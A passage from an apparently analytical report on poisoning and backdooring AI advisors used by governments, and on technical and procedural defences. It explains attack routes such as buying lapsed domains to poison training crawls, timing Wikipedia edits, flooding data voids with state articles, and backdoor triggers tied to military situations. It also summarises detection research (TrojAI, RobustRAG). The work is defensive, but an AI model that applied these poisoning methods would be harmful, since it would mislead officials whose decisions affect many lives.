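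*Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, by Gary Corn, a former chief lawyer of US Cyber Command, examines how far such blame would be justified. Corn explains that military deception is generally lawful, with narrow exceptions. The difficulty arises if false signals convince an enemy that troops are in a place where civilians live, and the enemy bombs it. The problem is older than AI. On D-Day, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy.

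Corn cites Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a non-binding text by legal experts, which links responsibility to control. Someone who seizes an enemy's weapon system is responsible for its use to the extent that he controls it and for as long as he does. Under the manual, he may also be responsible for harm he could foresee. Corn doubts that corrupting an enemy's decisions usually amounts to control. If it did, the side that dropped the bombs might escape its own duty to check the target.

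A decoy relies on an error by the enemy's software, while a backdoor that makes the software choose a particular wrong target is closer to steering the weapon. Conti wants backdoor triggers to work only in clearly defined military situations, to protect civilians. The more exactly an attacker can specify when and how a system fails, the harder it is for him to deny controlling it.

### Misleading a nuclear-armed state

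Conti lists an increased risk of enemy miscalculation as a benefit of poisoning and does not mention nuclear weapons, which both of the rivals he names have. Strategists worry about maintaining crisis stability, in which neither side feels pressure to strike first. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated an American missile attack, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. He later explained that the system had shown only a few missiles, and he expected a real first strike to be much larger.

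The odds formula shows why a false alarm that is harmless one month can be disastrous the next. Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times more likely during an attack than at other times. If an officer puts the odds of an attack at one to 100,000 on a quiet day, the alarm raises them to one to 100, and he will probably look for a fault. If he puts them at one to 100 during a crisis, the alarm raises them to ten to one. An attacker can therefore do harm without touching the warning system. If a manipulated advisor wrongly convinces officials that war is close, they will find every later false alarm more believable.

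Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes several ways AI could make such errors more likely. Developers would have to train early-warning software on simulated attacks, because there is hardly any real data on nuclear attack. Rivals or third parties might feed it false signals. If commanders came to trust it, they might remove the watch officers, or the officers might stop questioning it. A false signal from a third party would be especially dangerous because the victim would blame the state that seemed to be launching.

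Horowitz also presents the argument that people exaggerate these risks. Militaries test their systems strictly and want to keep control of nuclear weapons, and the United States promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's nuclear decision. Faster detection might also give leaders more time to think. Horowitz expects the danger to depend on how confident a state is that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. A state that doubts this is more likely to rely on automation it cannot trust. If he is right, poisoning would be most dangerous against a rival that already doubted its arsenal would survive.

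Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, but whoever makes the final decision still depends on warning software and advisors, whose reports could be manipulated. A rival may also use the same networks for conventional and nuclear forces, so poisoned data meant for one could affect the other.

Discovering poisoned data could be dangerous even if the poisoning had failed. A government that found corrupted targeting data during a crisis could not quickly tell whether its warning data were also corrupted, or whether the attacker was preparing a first strike. It might slow down and return to human judgement, which Conti would count as a success, or it might allow commanders to launch sooner. Geist and Blumenthal predicted in 2019 that states unsure of what their enemies were hiding would live in a "more jittery world".

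Some deception probably makes nuclear war less likely. Lin argues that states will protect their mobile missiles and submarines with decoys and other countermeasures as surveillance improves. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Geist's view that such deception may allow nuclear deterrence to hold, because an attacker could not be confident of destroying everything in one strike. A state that hides its missiles makes a rival more cautious, but corrupting the rival's information about whether those missiles are in the air could make it less cautious.

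Horowitz suggests agreements to reduce the risk of accidents. One, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, would have states share information about military systems that use machine learning. A government that found poisoned data could use the same channel to ask questions before it reacted. States could also promise to leave each other's early-warning data alone, but neither side could easily verify that promise, and the victim of a violation might not be able to prove who was responsible.

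## Protecting the data and the model

A government cannot count on a rival's promise to leave its data alone, so it has to protect its AI advisor's information itself. How much it can protect depends on whether it trains the model or buys one. The Pentagon did not train the models on GenAI.mil, so their developers control most of the earliest defences.

### Keeping a record of the training data

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and how it has changed since. The main official advice on keeping such records is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced it on 22 May and recommended it to defence contractors, federal agencies and the operators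 of national security systems and critical infrastructure.

Under this advice, a developer computes a hash for each file it collects. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer also adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and records every later change in a log that nobody can rewrite without leaving a trace. Before a training run, the developer checks the log's certificate and stops if the check fails.

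These records largely prevent a cheap attack in which someone buys lapsed web addresses that a collection still links to. The agencies estimate that buying enough addresses to poison a collection often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. If the collection includes a hash of each original item, the developer can discard any item that no longer matches, though this also removes honest pages that their owners have since corrected.

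Wikipedia publishes copies of itself at known times, so a vandal can time an edit to be copied before anyone reverses it. The agencies suggest copying pages in random order or freezing edits until somebody has reviewed them, though they concede that a reviewer may miss a subtle edit.

Most web text has no trusted original to compare with. A hash shows only that a text has not changed, so an article on X's own news site about its routine exercise passes every check. Hershkovitz adds that tracking the origins of a large collection creates a huge number of records, and that a log nobody can erase may conflict with privacy laws that require deletion.

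Provenance helps the buyer of a finished model even less. The agencies advise buyers to ask the developer to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. But a developer is unlikely to know about well-made poison, so it could honestly certify this for a poisoned model.

### Filtering by source and by subject

A developer can also leave out text it distrusts. Tilde, a Latvian company, did this for TildeOpen, a language model for 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in *TildeOpen LLM* how they first removed pages from blacklisted websites, including sites blocked in the EU for spreading propaganda. The remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics,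 history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 per cent of them.

A blacklist is precise but easy to evade, because state wording also spreads through other publishers' pages, as Waight and colleagues found for China. Tilde's filter removes text by subject, regardless of who published it, so it can catch copies on any site. But it probably also deleted exiled journalists' reports on the war and Russian historians' work on Stalin's deportations.

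The 5 per cent figure does not show how much of the deleted text was propaganda. The benchmarks that Bergmanis and colleagues used on the base model measure grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so they do not show whether the filter changed the model's answers about Ukraine. For a model meant mainly to write good Latvian or Estonian, losing some Russian text on politics may be acceptable. The loss would matter more to an intelligence service, because its advisor would know less about how Russians argue with one another about the war. The advisor might also depend more on web searches for these subjects, which could return the Pravda network's articles.

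For crawled web text, the allied agencies call judgments about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and instead suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites, since a manipulator would have to plant it on all of them. This works against someone with ten pages but does much less against the Pravda network, which has many sites. It also favours any state whose articles other sites copy.

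Removing copies is a milder filter because nobody has to judge a text's politics. Tilde's software marked a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had already appeared, and a whole document if more than half of it was duplicates. This should reduce an article reprinted on a hundred sites to roughly one copy, but translations and rewritten versions survive. The method is also hardest to apply to the languages with the most text. Tilde checked French and German only within each source collection, and for English it relied on whatever duplicate removal the collections' compilers had already done.

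The agencies also recommend adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data. The 250-document study, published later in 2025, casts doubt on whether this works against backdoors, since 20 times more clean text made almost no difference to the attack. The advice may still work against planted opinions, which other text can contradict.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

If poisoned data gets past the filters, a developer or buyer can look for its effects in the model. The largest public effort to develop ways of doing this was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes how evaluators built clean and backdoored models and had competing teams write software to tell them apart on hidden test sets.

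Some teams used weight analysis, which looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal numbers. It is fast because nobody has to run the model, but it works best when the model is small and there are similar models to compare it with. Others used trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. This was arguably the more successful method as models grew, but it takes far more computing. Hershkovitz notes that it also depends on the trigger being small and stable. If the trigger is a subject or a turn in a conversation, there are too many possible inputs to search.

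In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators ran the same detectors on a small set of models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was close to random guessing. Weaker triggers had barely affected the detectors in an earlier round on question answering, so the drop is not inevitable. But X might accept a trigger that works half the time if many officials will ask the question.

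Detectors also raise false alarms, because clean models learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that can look like backdoors. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, and a detector flags 95 per cent of backdoored models and 5 per cent of clean ones, only about 16 per cent of the flagged models would have one. A government would therefore investigate roughly six models for each real backdoor it found.

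The evaluators also tried linear probes, simple programs that detect an active backdoor from a model's internal activity. These usually worked very well, but the evaluators had trained them on examples of the triggered behaviour, which a government looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

TrojAI did not cover the largest models, which Reese and colleagues define for this purpose as those with more than about seven billion parameters. The models that officials now consult are almost certainly much larger. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's biggest language models, so a clean result from them should give a government little reassurance.

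### Comparing versions and repairing models

A government can make a simpler check, without knowing how any poisoning works, by putting a fixed set of test questions to each new version of its advisor and comparing the answers with earlier ones. The allied agencies similarly recommend monitoring a system's inputs and outputs for change. They add that slow change probably means the world no longer matches the training data, while an abrupt change more likely means an attack.

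The check needs a lot of questions. If the old version called a blockade likely in 60 per cent of 200 answers and the new version did so in 50 per cent of 200, the typical size of a chance difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.05$$

or five points. A ten-point drop is then suspicious but not conclusive. With 2,000 different questions, chance differences shrink to about 1.6 points and a ten-point drop is unmistakable. It still would not show the cause, because developers change a model's habits for their own reasons with every release.

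The agencies' distinction between slow and abrupt change would also miss a state's easiest tactic, publishing steadily for years. If X's articles make each new version two points less likely to predict a blockade, the advisor moves ten points over five versions without ever setting off an alarm set at five points. American analysts' day-by-day comparisons in 1973 had the same flaw. A government should therefore compare every version with one fixed old version, using invented crises so that changes in the world don't alter the right answers.

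Even then, two versions trained on the same earlier web crawl will share its slant, and a backdoor will stay hidden unless one of the questions contains its trigger. The government also has to keep the questions secret, or X can check its planted material against them.

Repairing a compromised model is harder than detecting the problem. The TrojAI teams tried rejecting suspicious inputs, removing triggers from inputs and altering the model itself. Some methods weakened backdoors while keeping most of the model's ability, but Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can be certain a treated model is clean. In the experiments described earlier, ordinary post-training removed much of a planted preference but left backdoors in place.

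Hershkovitz considers full retraining on verified clean data the most reliable remedy. Training Tilde's 30-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 million processor-hours on 768 processors, or roughly 80 days. A government that found a backdoor during a crisis would not have that long, and it would need to know which documents to leave out. Switching to another developer's model is more practical, though that developer may have trained on the same crawl.

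### Choosing what the advisor may read

Governments have much more control over what an advisor retrieves than over what its model has learned. The simplest defence is to let the advisor search only an approved collection of sources. This would keep out the Pravda network, but a trusted outlet may still repeat a false claim in good faith.

An approved collection also excludes the obscure local sources that analysts often need most. A collection limited to well-known international outlets might have had no article on the Estonian treason case, for which ChatGPT relied on TASS. An advisor that reports finding no reliable sources is more useful than one that relies on TASS, but an official in a hurry may then ask a commercial chatbot.

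Other defences leave the collection open and try to keep planted pages out of the top results. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposes two such defences but concedes that both may fail if the planted document is easy to retrieve. An ordinary article headed "State X begins annual naval exercise" is a good match for a question about X's fleet, so a propagandist needs no trick to get it retrieved.

Software can also group the retrieved documents by original source and count each group once, which would have corrected the estimate in the earlier example of five copied reports. It can look for shared wording, a credited news agency or the order of publication. To find translated copies, it has to compare embeddings. But independent reports of one event also have similar embeddings, so the software will sometimes count them as one. It also cannot trace a hidden source, so it would have failed on the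 reports of the Niger story that allied services passed on.

According to *RAGSentinel* (2026), TrustRAG removes clusters of documents that look like an attack, then has the model compare the remaining documents with its own knowledge. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRA-RAG* that such a check is weak when the model knows too little to recognise a false text. The check might help with false claims about the history of Crimea, but not with those about this month's fleet movements.

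### Answering from each document separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a way to limit the damage from a planted document that does get through. In its simplest form, their system, RobustRAG, gives the model one document at a time and asks for an answer from that document alone, or "I don't know". It then counts the answers, leaving out any "I don't know" responses. If the answers are free text, it can count their keywords and have the model write a final answer from the common ones.

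If the model answers from each document separately, a planted document can corrupt only its own answer. This makes two attacks that Tan and colleagues list much less effective. In one, a planted text calls the correct answer outdated and offers a false "latest" one. In the other, a single document makes the system refuse to answer.

Imagine that an official asks whether X is preparing a blockade and the advisor retrieves ten documents. Seven support answer A, that it is, and three support answer B, that this is an exercise. If X replaces one of the seven with a document supporting B, the count is six to four and A still wins. If it replaces two, the count is five to five. In general, if $a$ documents support A and $b$ support B, A survives $k$ replacements as long as

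$$a - k > b + k, \quad \text{that is,} \quad k < \frac{a-b}{2}$$

Here $k$ must be less than two, so one planted document cannot change the majority, whatever it contains. Two can produce a tie, which may be enough for X if officials respond to divided evidence by waiting.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on small sets of questions, using ten passages from Google Search, one of which could be malicious. They could guarantee a correct answer to about 70 per cent of multiple-choice questions and to 26 to 38 per cent of open-ended questions with short answers. Without the defence they could guarantee none. The defence cut the success rate of actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, from over 90 per cent to about 10 per cent. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed on most of the question sets. The models used in these tests are now old.

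The method needs more computing, because the model has to answer ten times instead of once. For intelligence work, a bigger problem may be that the model misses what documents show only in combination. For example, one document might report that a hospital near the port is clearing beds, another that an insurer has cancelled cover, and a third that a naval unit has called back its crews. Together they suggest a blockade, but a model that reads each one alone may answer "I don't know" three times. Xiang and colleagues can also give the model documents in groups. In one test, groups of three removed a seven-point loss of accuracy, but with grouping, one planted document can corrupt the answer of its whole group.

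A flood of planted pages defeats the count itself. Xiang and colleagues accept that no method can work from the documents alone unless the useful honest ones outnumber the malicious ones. They expect few malicious pages in a web search because an attacker is unlikely to compromise all the top-ranked sites. A state that publishes in bulk does not have to compromise any. If a share $s$ of the pages that match a question are planted, and the advisor in effect draws ten at random, the chance that it gets no more than one planted page is

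$$(1-s)^{10} + 10\,s\,(1-s)^9$$

That is 91 per cent if 5 per cent of the pages are planted, 38 per cent if 20 per cent are, and 0.2 per cent if 60 per cent are. The planted share is probably small on a subject that the world's press covers. It may be very large in a data void, where planting is easiest, so the guarantee is weakest there.

Newer methods tolerate somewhat more poisoned text. Tan and colleagues compare many small combinations of the retrieved texts and look for a cluster of similar meaning that contains more than half of them. In one test with 20 per cent of the texts poisoned, the system answered correctly 71 per cent of the time and gave the attacker's answer 1 per cent of the time. Their guarantee also requires a clean majority, but of combinations rather than texts. Ten texts make 45 pairs. Two planted texts leave 28 clean pairs, which is a majority, but three leave only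 21. Tan and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that heavier poisoning would be prohibitively expensive. That may be true of a large general database, but the Kalamazoo Beacon reached the top of a ChatGPT answer with 16 articles.

Grouping documents by source before counting the answers would help, because eight copies of one story would then get one vote. X would have to write different stories for sites that look unrelated, which takes more work. But any majority method can reject a true report. If nine documents describe an exercise and one reports crews loading mines, the method discards the document that matters most. An advisor using this method should show the official the dissenting report along with the majority answer.

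### Signing and cross-checking live feeds

Signatures can protect live feeds as well as files. If every ship's transponder had signed its position messages with its own secret key, an outsider could not have faked HMS Defender's voyage to Sevastopol in 2021. Hershkovitz writes that signing data where it is collected gives a firmer guarantee than statistical checks can, but works poorly for large volumes of real-time data. Shipowners would also have to fit new equipment, and X could still sign false positions for its own ships.

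Cameras and editing software can attach a similar signed record, called content credentials, to a picture. The record can include the picture's origin and later edits, so it could have dated the old image that people passed off as battle damage at Adampur air base. The allied agencies stress that credentials alone do not show whether a picture is true. For example, a signed satellite image can be authentic even if the launcher it shows is an inflatable decoy.

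Other sensors can expose the decoy, unless the deceiver has also faked the signals that tell operators where to point them. Operators can rely less on those signals by picking some targets at random. If they photograph one of 20 ports at random each day, the chance that they will have photographed the port where X is really loading mines is about 51 per cent after two weeks and 79 per cent after 30 days, ignoring cloud. Each random picture leaves one fewer for the port where something seems to be happening.

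Few governments could sign and cross-check every data feed. They could choose which feeds to protect first by using Bissey and colleagues' method, which ranks false observations by how much they damage a system's decisions.

### Whether layers add up

The US standards institute, NIST, publishes a classification of attacks on machine learning that defenders can use as a checklist. Its 2025 edition sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For systems that generate text, the main classes are attacks through the supply chain, such as poisoned training data, attacks by the person typing the prompt, and attacks through outside material the system reads. If X times a real naval exercise to exploit a model's known habits, the exercise fits none of these classes comfortably, because nobody has tampered with anything, and none of the defences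 above would stop it.

Hershkovitz concludes that no single defence can reliably prevent poisoning and recommends combining prevention, robust training, detection and repair. Reese and colleagues also advise using several safeguards. The evidence supports this advice, since every defence described here has a gap that a capable state could find, but combining defences does not necessarily close the gaps.

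If each of four layers misses half of all attacks and their misses are independent, one attack in 16 gets through all four. But the layers may miss the same attacks. If four attacks in ten are plausible, well-written articles that no layer recognises, and each layer misses a sixth of the rest, each still misses half of all attacks, but about 40 per cent get through all four. Extra layers can also reject more honest documents. If each wrongly rejects 5 per cent, four together can reject almost 19 per cent.

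A government gains most from combining defences that fail on different attacks. For example, a signature check that catches altered files works well alongside a count of independent sources, which catches copied stories. Two programs that both look for statistically odd text will tend to miss the same well-written article. Hershkovitz also reports that many of the best detectors do little better than chance when less than 1 per cent of the data is poisoned.

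Hershkovitz considers keeping poisoned data out of training the most effective intervention. That is probably right for a developer, but a government that buys its model can only ask for assurances about the training data. Most public evidence of foreign propaganda in chatbots' answers also concerns material they retrieve from the web. For that government, software that traces retrieved documents to their original sources would probably be a better first purchase than a search for backdoors in the model.

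## Protecting the decision: analysts, leaders and procedures

Software can remove copied pages from an advisor's results, but an official still has to decide whether to believe the answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame this partly on faulty automated identification and on crews' established practice of relying on the automated settings. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output when it should be believed. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had identified the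 aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

### How people use machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment with a national-security task. They showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked whether each plane was friendly or hostile. A human analyst or an algorithm then offered an opinion, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could change their answer. People with moderate knowledge of AI relied on the algorithm most, and those who knew less or more relied on it less. Many senior officials probably have about that moderate level of knowledge, having used a chatbot for a year or two without learning much about how it works. But the researchers counted changes towards the right answer as well as the wrong one, so the results don't show who is most likely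 to defer to a machine when it is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent.

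By the researchers' count, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than trust.

If half the advice was correct, 45 per cent of all trials would be 90 per cent of the trials with correct advice, so the figure very likely includes people whose first answer was already correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

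The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the advisor, human or machine, as thoroughly tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6). Trusting a tested advisor more is sensible in general, but a well-poisoned model performs normally on ordinary tests, so describing it as tested would lead people to trust it more than they should.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of an AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially when the strike threatened heavy collateral damage.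 The team found no automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study. The experiments compared trust in the two sources and did not test whether soldiers notice a planted error.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some films carried labels like those an AI vision system adds, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no detectable effect on the cadets' choices. But the cadets could see for themselves whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera, while an official who asks an AI advisor whether X will blockade its neighbour can't check the answer by looking.

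The experiment closest to the case of a secretly corrupted advisor had only 15 participants. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked them to set up a work laptop with help from a cybersecurity chatbot. The chatbot gave sound advice on three tasks. The researchers then secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants were most suspicious when the advice clashed with what they already knew. They were most trusting about antivirus software, where the false justification matched their own beliefs, which is consistent with Magruder's principle. But the researchers had told participants to act on the chatbot's advice, and participants could not look anything up online,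 so officials might do better.

People seem to defer to an AI most when they cannot check its answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. An official who asks a specialist question outside her own field is closer to the participants who showed the bias.

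Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* explains that much less is known about errors of omission, in which leaders fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues' design could not measure them. Yet X would want leaders to make this kind of error before a blockade, and Egypt led Israel into it in 1973.

### Warnings, explanations and training

Warnings lower trust in AI advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in a language model's answers. On a seven-point scale, willingness to rely on the advice averaged 4.2 among the 250 people without the interface and 3.2 among the 238 with it. Ratings of the AI's capability fell by the same amount, so the warning lowered people's opinion of the system in general. This loss of trust helps people whose advisor is corrupt but harms those whose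 advisor is sound.

Explanations have a similar weakness. In the Israeli study, more detailed information closed the gap between trust in the machine and trust in human officers. But if X has planted the documents, a detailed explanation will consist largely of X's reasons. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs push users to verify an answer independently, while poor explanations can increase misplaced trust among people who know little about AI. An explanation that names the original source of each claim is therefore more useful than one that makes the argument easier to follow.

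Showing people the AI's confidence can also backfire. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement, but that they also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that setting was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and pass the rest to people. That is reasonable when the AI's errors are accidental, but a deceiver tries to make the AI confidently wrong, and under this policy no person would review those cases.

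The cadets' results are the best evidence for training, but they do not prove that it works. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were better at the task before they received any advice. They got 77 per cent correct in practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians. The researchers still found a difference after controlling for practice scores, but they say they cannot show that training caused it.

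In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology, according to Defense One. It proposed adding deception scenarios to simulations and holding war games between people and machines, so that officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice. Later commentary suggested that instructors note when officers override a wrong algorithm and have them explain why. No published results show whether the PLA has done this or whether it helps. Asking for reasons seems wiser than counting overrides, because people tend to inflate whatever their superiors count. American units in Vietnam, for example, exaggerated enemy deaths when commanders treated the body count as a measure of progress (Gallitelli, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*).

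### Treating the advisor as a source

Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires American analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate what the sources report from their own inferences, and consider alternative explanations. McMahon (2024), a senior US government analyst, assessed whether AI could meet these standards. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* lists as an open research question how to verify that a model's summaries can be traced to their sources.

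The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects that within a couple of years AI co-workers will "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", Lawfare reports. If the same model writes and checks a draft, a slant it absorbed in training will probably pass the check, so a person or another developer's model should do the checking.

OODA Loop's *A Spy's Guide to Running AI* compares a language model to a well-placed human spy who has learned what his handlers want to hear and fills gaps with inference. Officers who run spies ask how a source could know what he reports. An analyst can do the same with an AI advisor by asking which document each sentence of its answer came from, who first made the claim, and how that person could have known. If there is no answer to these questions, the analyst should label the sentence as the model's inference.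 This takes time, and staff will probably skip it for routine questions.

Heuer, the former CIA officer, also developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks on a grid whether each piece of evidence fits each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them. An AI advisor could fill in the grid in seconds, but a person should choose the explanations and always include "X is staging this". In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested the method with 50 intelligence analysts and found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. It may also have made the analysts' judgements less consistent.

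An analyst using a deception checklist considers whether the opponent has the motive and means to deceive, how it has behaved before, and how far it controls the sources. Suppose an AI advisor reports that a blockade is very unlikely and recommends sending two destroyers away on a planned visit. The analyst traces the six pieces of evidence behind the report.

| Evidence | Origin | Could X have shaped it? |
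|---|---|---|
| Notice of an annual exercise | X's navy | Yes |
| News report on the exercise | X's state agency | Yes |
| Article on a regional website | Copied from the agency | Yes |
| Think-tank note | Cites the agency | Yes |
| Minelayers' tracked positions | Broadcast by X's ships | Yes |
| Photograph of minelayers in port | Commercial satellite, four days ago | Only by staging the ships |

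X has a motive, since it gains if the destroyers leave, and it has the means. Suppose the odds of a blockade were one to four beforehand, and each item is half as likely before a blockade as before a genuine exercise. If all six were independent, the odds would fall to

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \frac{1}{256}$$

or about 0.4 per cent. If X would have produced the first five whatever it intended, only the photograph counts, and the odds are one to eight, or 11 per cent. A government that wants its destroyers nearby whenever the risk exceeds 5 per cent should keep them there and order a new photograph. The analyst should not go further and treat X's announcements as signs of a blockade, since X would have made them either way.

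### Attacking one's own advisor

A red team is a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. To test an advisor, it needs what X would have: a commercial version of the model, and the ability to add pages to an isolated copy of the web or document collection. Its most useful result would be a measure of the effort required, such as how many pages and days it took to change the answer to a given question. A red team's failure would not show that the advisor is safe, since the researchers who attacked KataGo kept finding new ways to beat it after each repair. Defense One's article recommends structured red-teaming and exercises in which the opposing force has its own AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception equipment.

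War games can test the people who use an AI advisor, much as red teams test the software. Organisers could give some staffs a sound advisor and others a corrupted one, without telling them which they have, and record who objects. They need both groups because a staff that rejects all advice will catch every planted error. We found no published war game of this kind with officials. It would also need a fairly large number of staffs. If six of ten staffs rejected the corrupted advisor and three of ten rejected the sound one, the difference could easily be due to chance.

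A war game also avoids a problem that Pfaff (2026) describes in *From Reliability to Fit*. Reliability scores work for identifying vehicles, because someone can check the answer, but not for forecasts of an enemy's intentions, which may remain disputable even afterwards. In a war game the organisers decide what X intends, so they know which advice was wrong. For real operations, Pfaff wants commanders to reassess in each round of decisions whether the system's picture still fits events. He also cites the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. If so, an advisor that has been right for a year needs more surprise tests than a new one.

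CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* proposes a responsible-AI officer in each unit who would record system flaws and user mistakes, much as the military services already record accidents.

### Procedures around the advisor

In the aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. Most chatbots don't require this, but an agency could ask analysts to write down a short estimate before consulting the AI advisor. This would take a few minutes and leave a record of who changed their mind and why.

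Agencies can also keep some human reporting out of the AI advisor. Krohley argues that first-hand observation will grow more valuable as synthetic content spreads, and he wants soldiers and researchers to write structured reports that feed military AI. Those reports would improve the advisor's answers, but if every attaché's report goes into the advisor, leaders lose a separate account to compare with those answers. A government could feed in most reports and send a few only to senior officials, as long as the writers of those few haven't used the same chatbots.

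Secrecy makes it harder for X to rehearse. In the two-port game, X gained its advantage by knowing the defender's habits. Washington has announced which companies' models run on GenAI.mil, so X knows roughly what to practise on. The government can still keep the version, the standing instructions and the list of preferred sources secret. However, secrecy also stops outside researchers from examining the system and finding its flaws, and instructions that thousands of staff can see will probably leak.

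Varying the questions requires less secrecy. Staff can ask whether X will blockade its neighbour, whether the exercise is genuine, and how X would hide a blockade if it planned one. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to reach a correct conclusion from its ability to keep that conclusion under pressure, and notes that current benchmarks test almost only the first. An answer that changes with the wording is a weak basis for a decision, whether or not X has interfered. A consistent answer is less informative, because every version of the question may retrieve the same planted pages.

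A government can also choose among several models at random. If the details X has arranged sway one model 90 per cent of the time and two others 50 per cent of the time, X's chance falls to about 63 per cent. X could respond by looking for details that sway all three, but those are harder to find.

Decisions that nobody can undo need the strictest checks. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that analyse intelligence or rank options for commanders. Before a strike, a government could require at least one line of evidence that neither X nor the advisor could have shaped, and a named official who vouches for it. The same rule should apply to advice to stand down, because any mines X lays while the destroyers are away would be hard to clear. Rules alone may change little. War on the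 Rocks argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria decide whether officers exercise judgement or treat it as an obstacle. If a commander rewards only speed, officers will not check the advice.

### The cost of suspicion

Each of these measures makes officials reject some sound advice. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are corrupted, and that training raises the share of corrupted recommendations that staff catch from 30 to 60 per cent, but also raises the share of sound ones they reject from 10 to 30 per cent. Staff then catch six more corrupted recommendations and reject 196 more sound ones. The training is worthwhile only if following one corrupted recommendation does more harm than rejecting about 33 sound ones. That may be true for a missile strike, but it is very unlikely to be true for a routine briefing.

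James Angleton, who ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974, is the usual example of suspicion that did more harm than the threat. He had reason to be wary, since his friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, had turned out to be a Soviet spy. In 1961 a KGB officer named Anatoliy Golitsyn defected and convinced Angleton that Moscow had an agent inside the CIA and would send false defectors to discredit Golitsyn. After that, anyone who contradicted Golitsyn seemed to confirm his prediction, including Yuri Nosenko, the genuine defector whom the CIA locked up.

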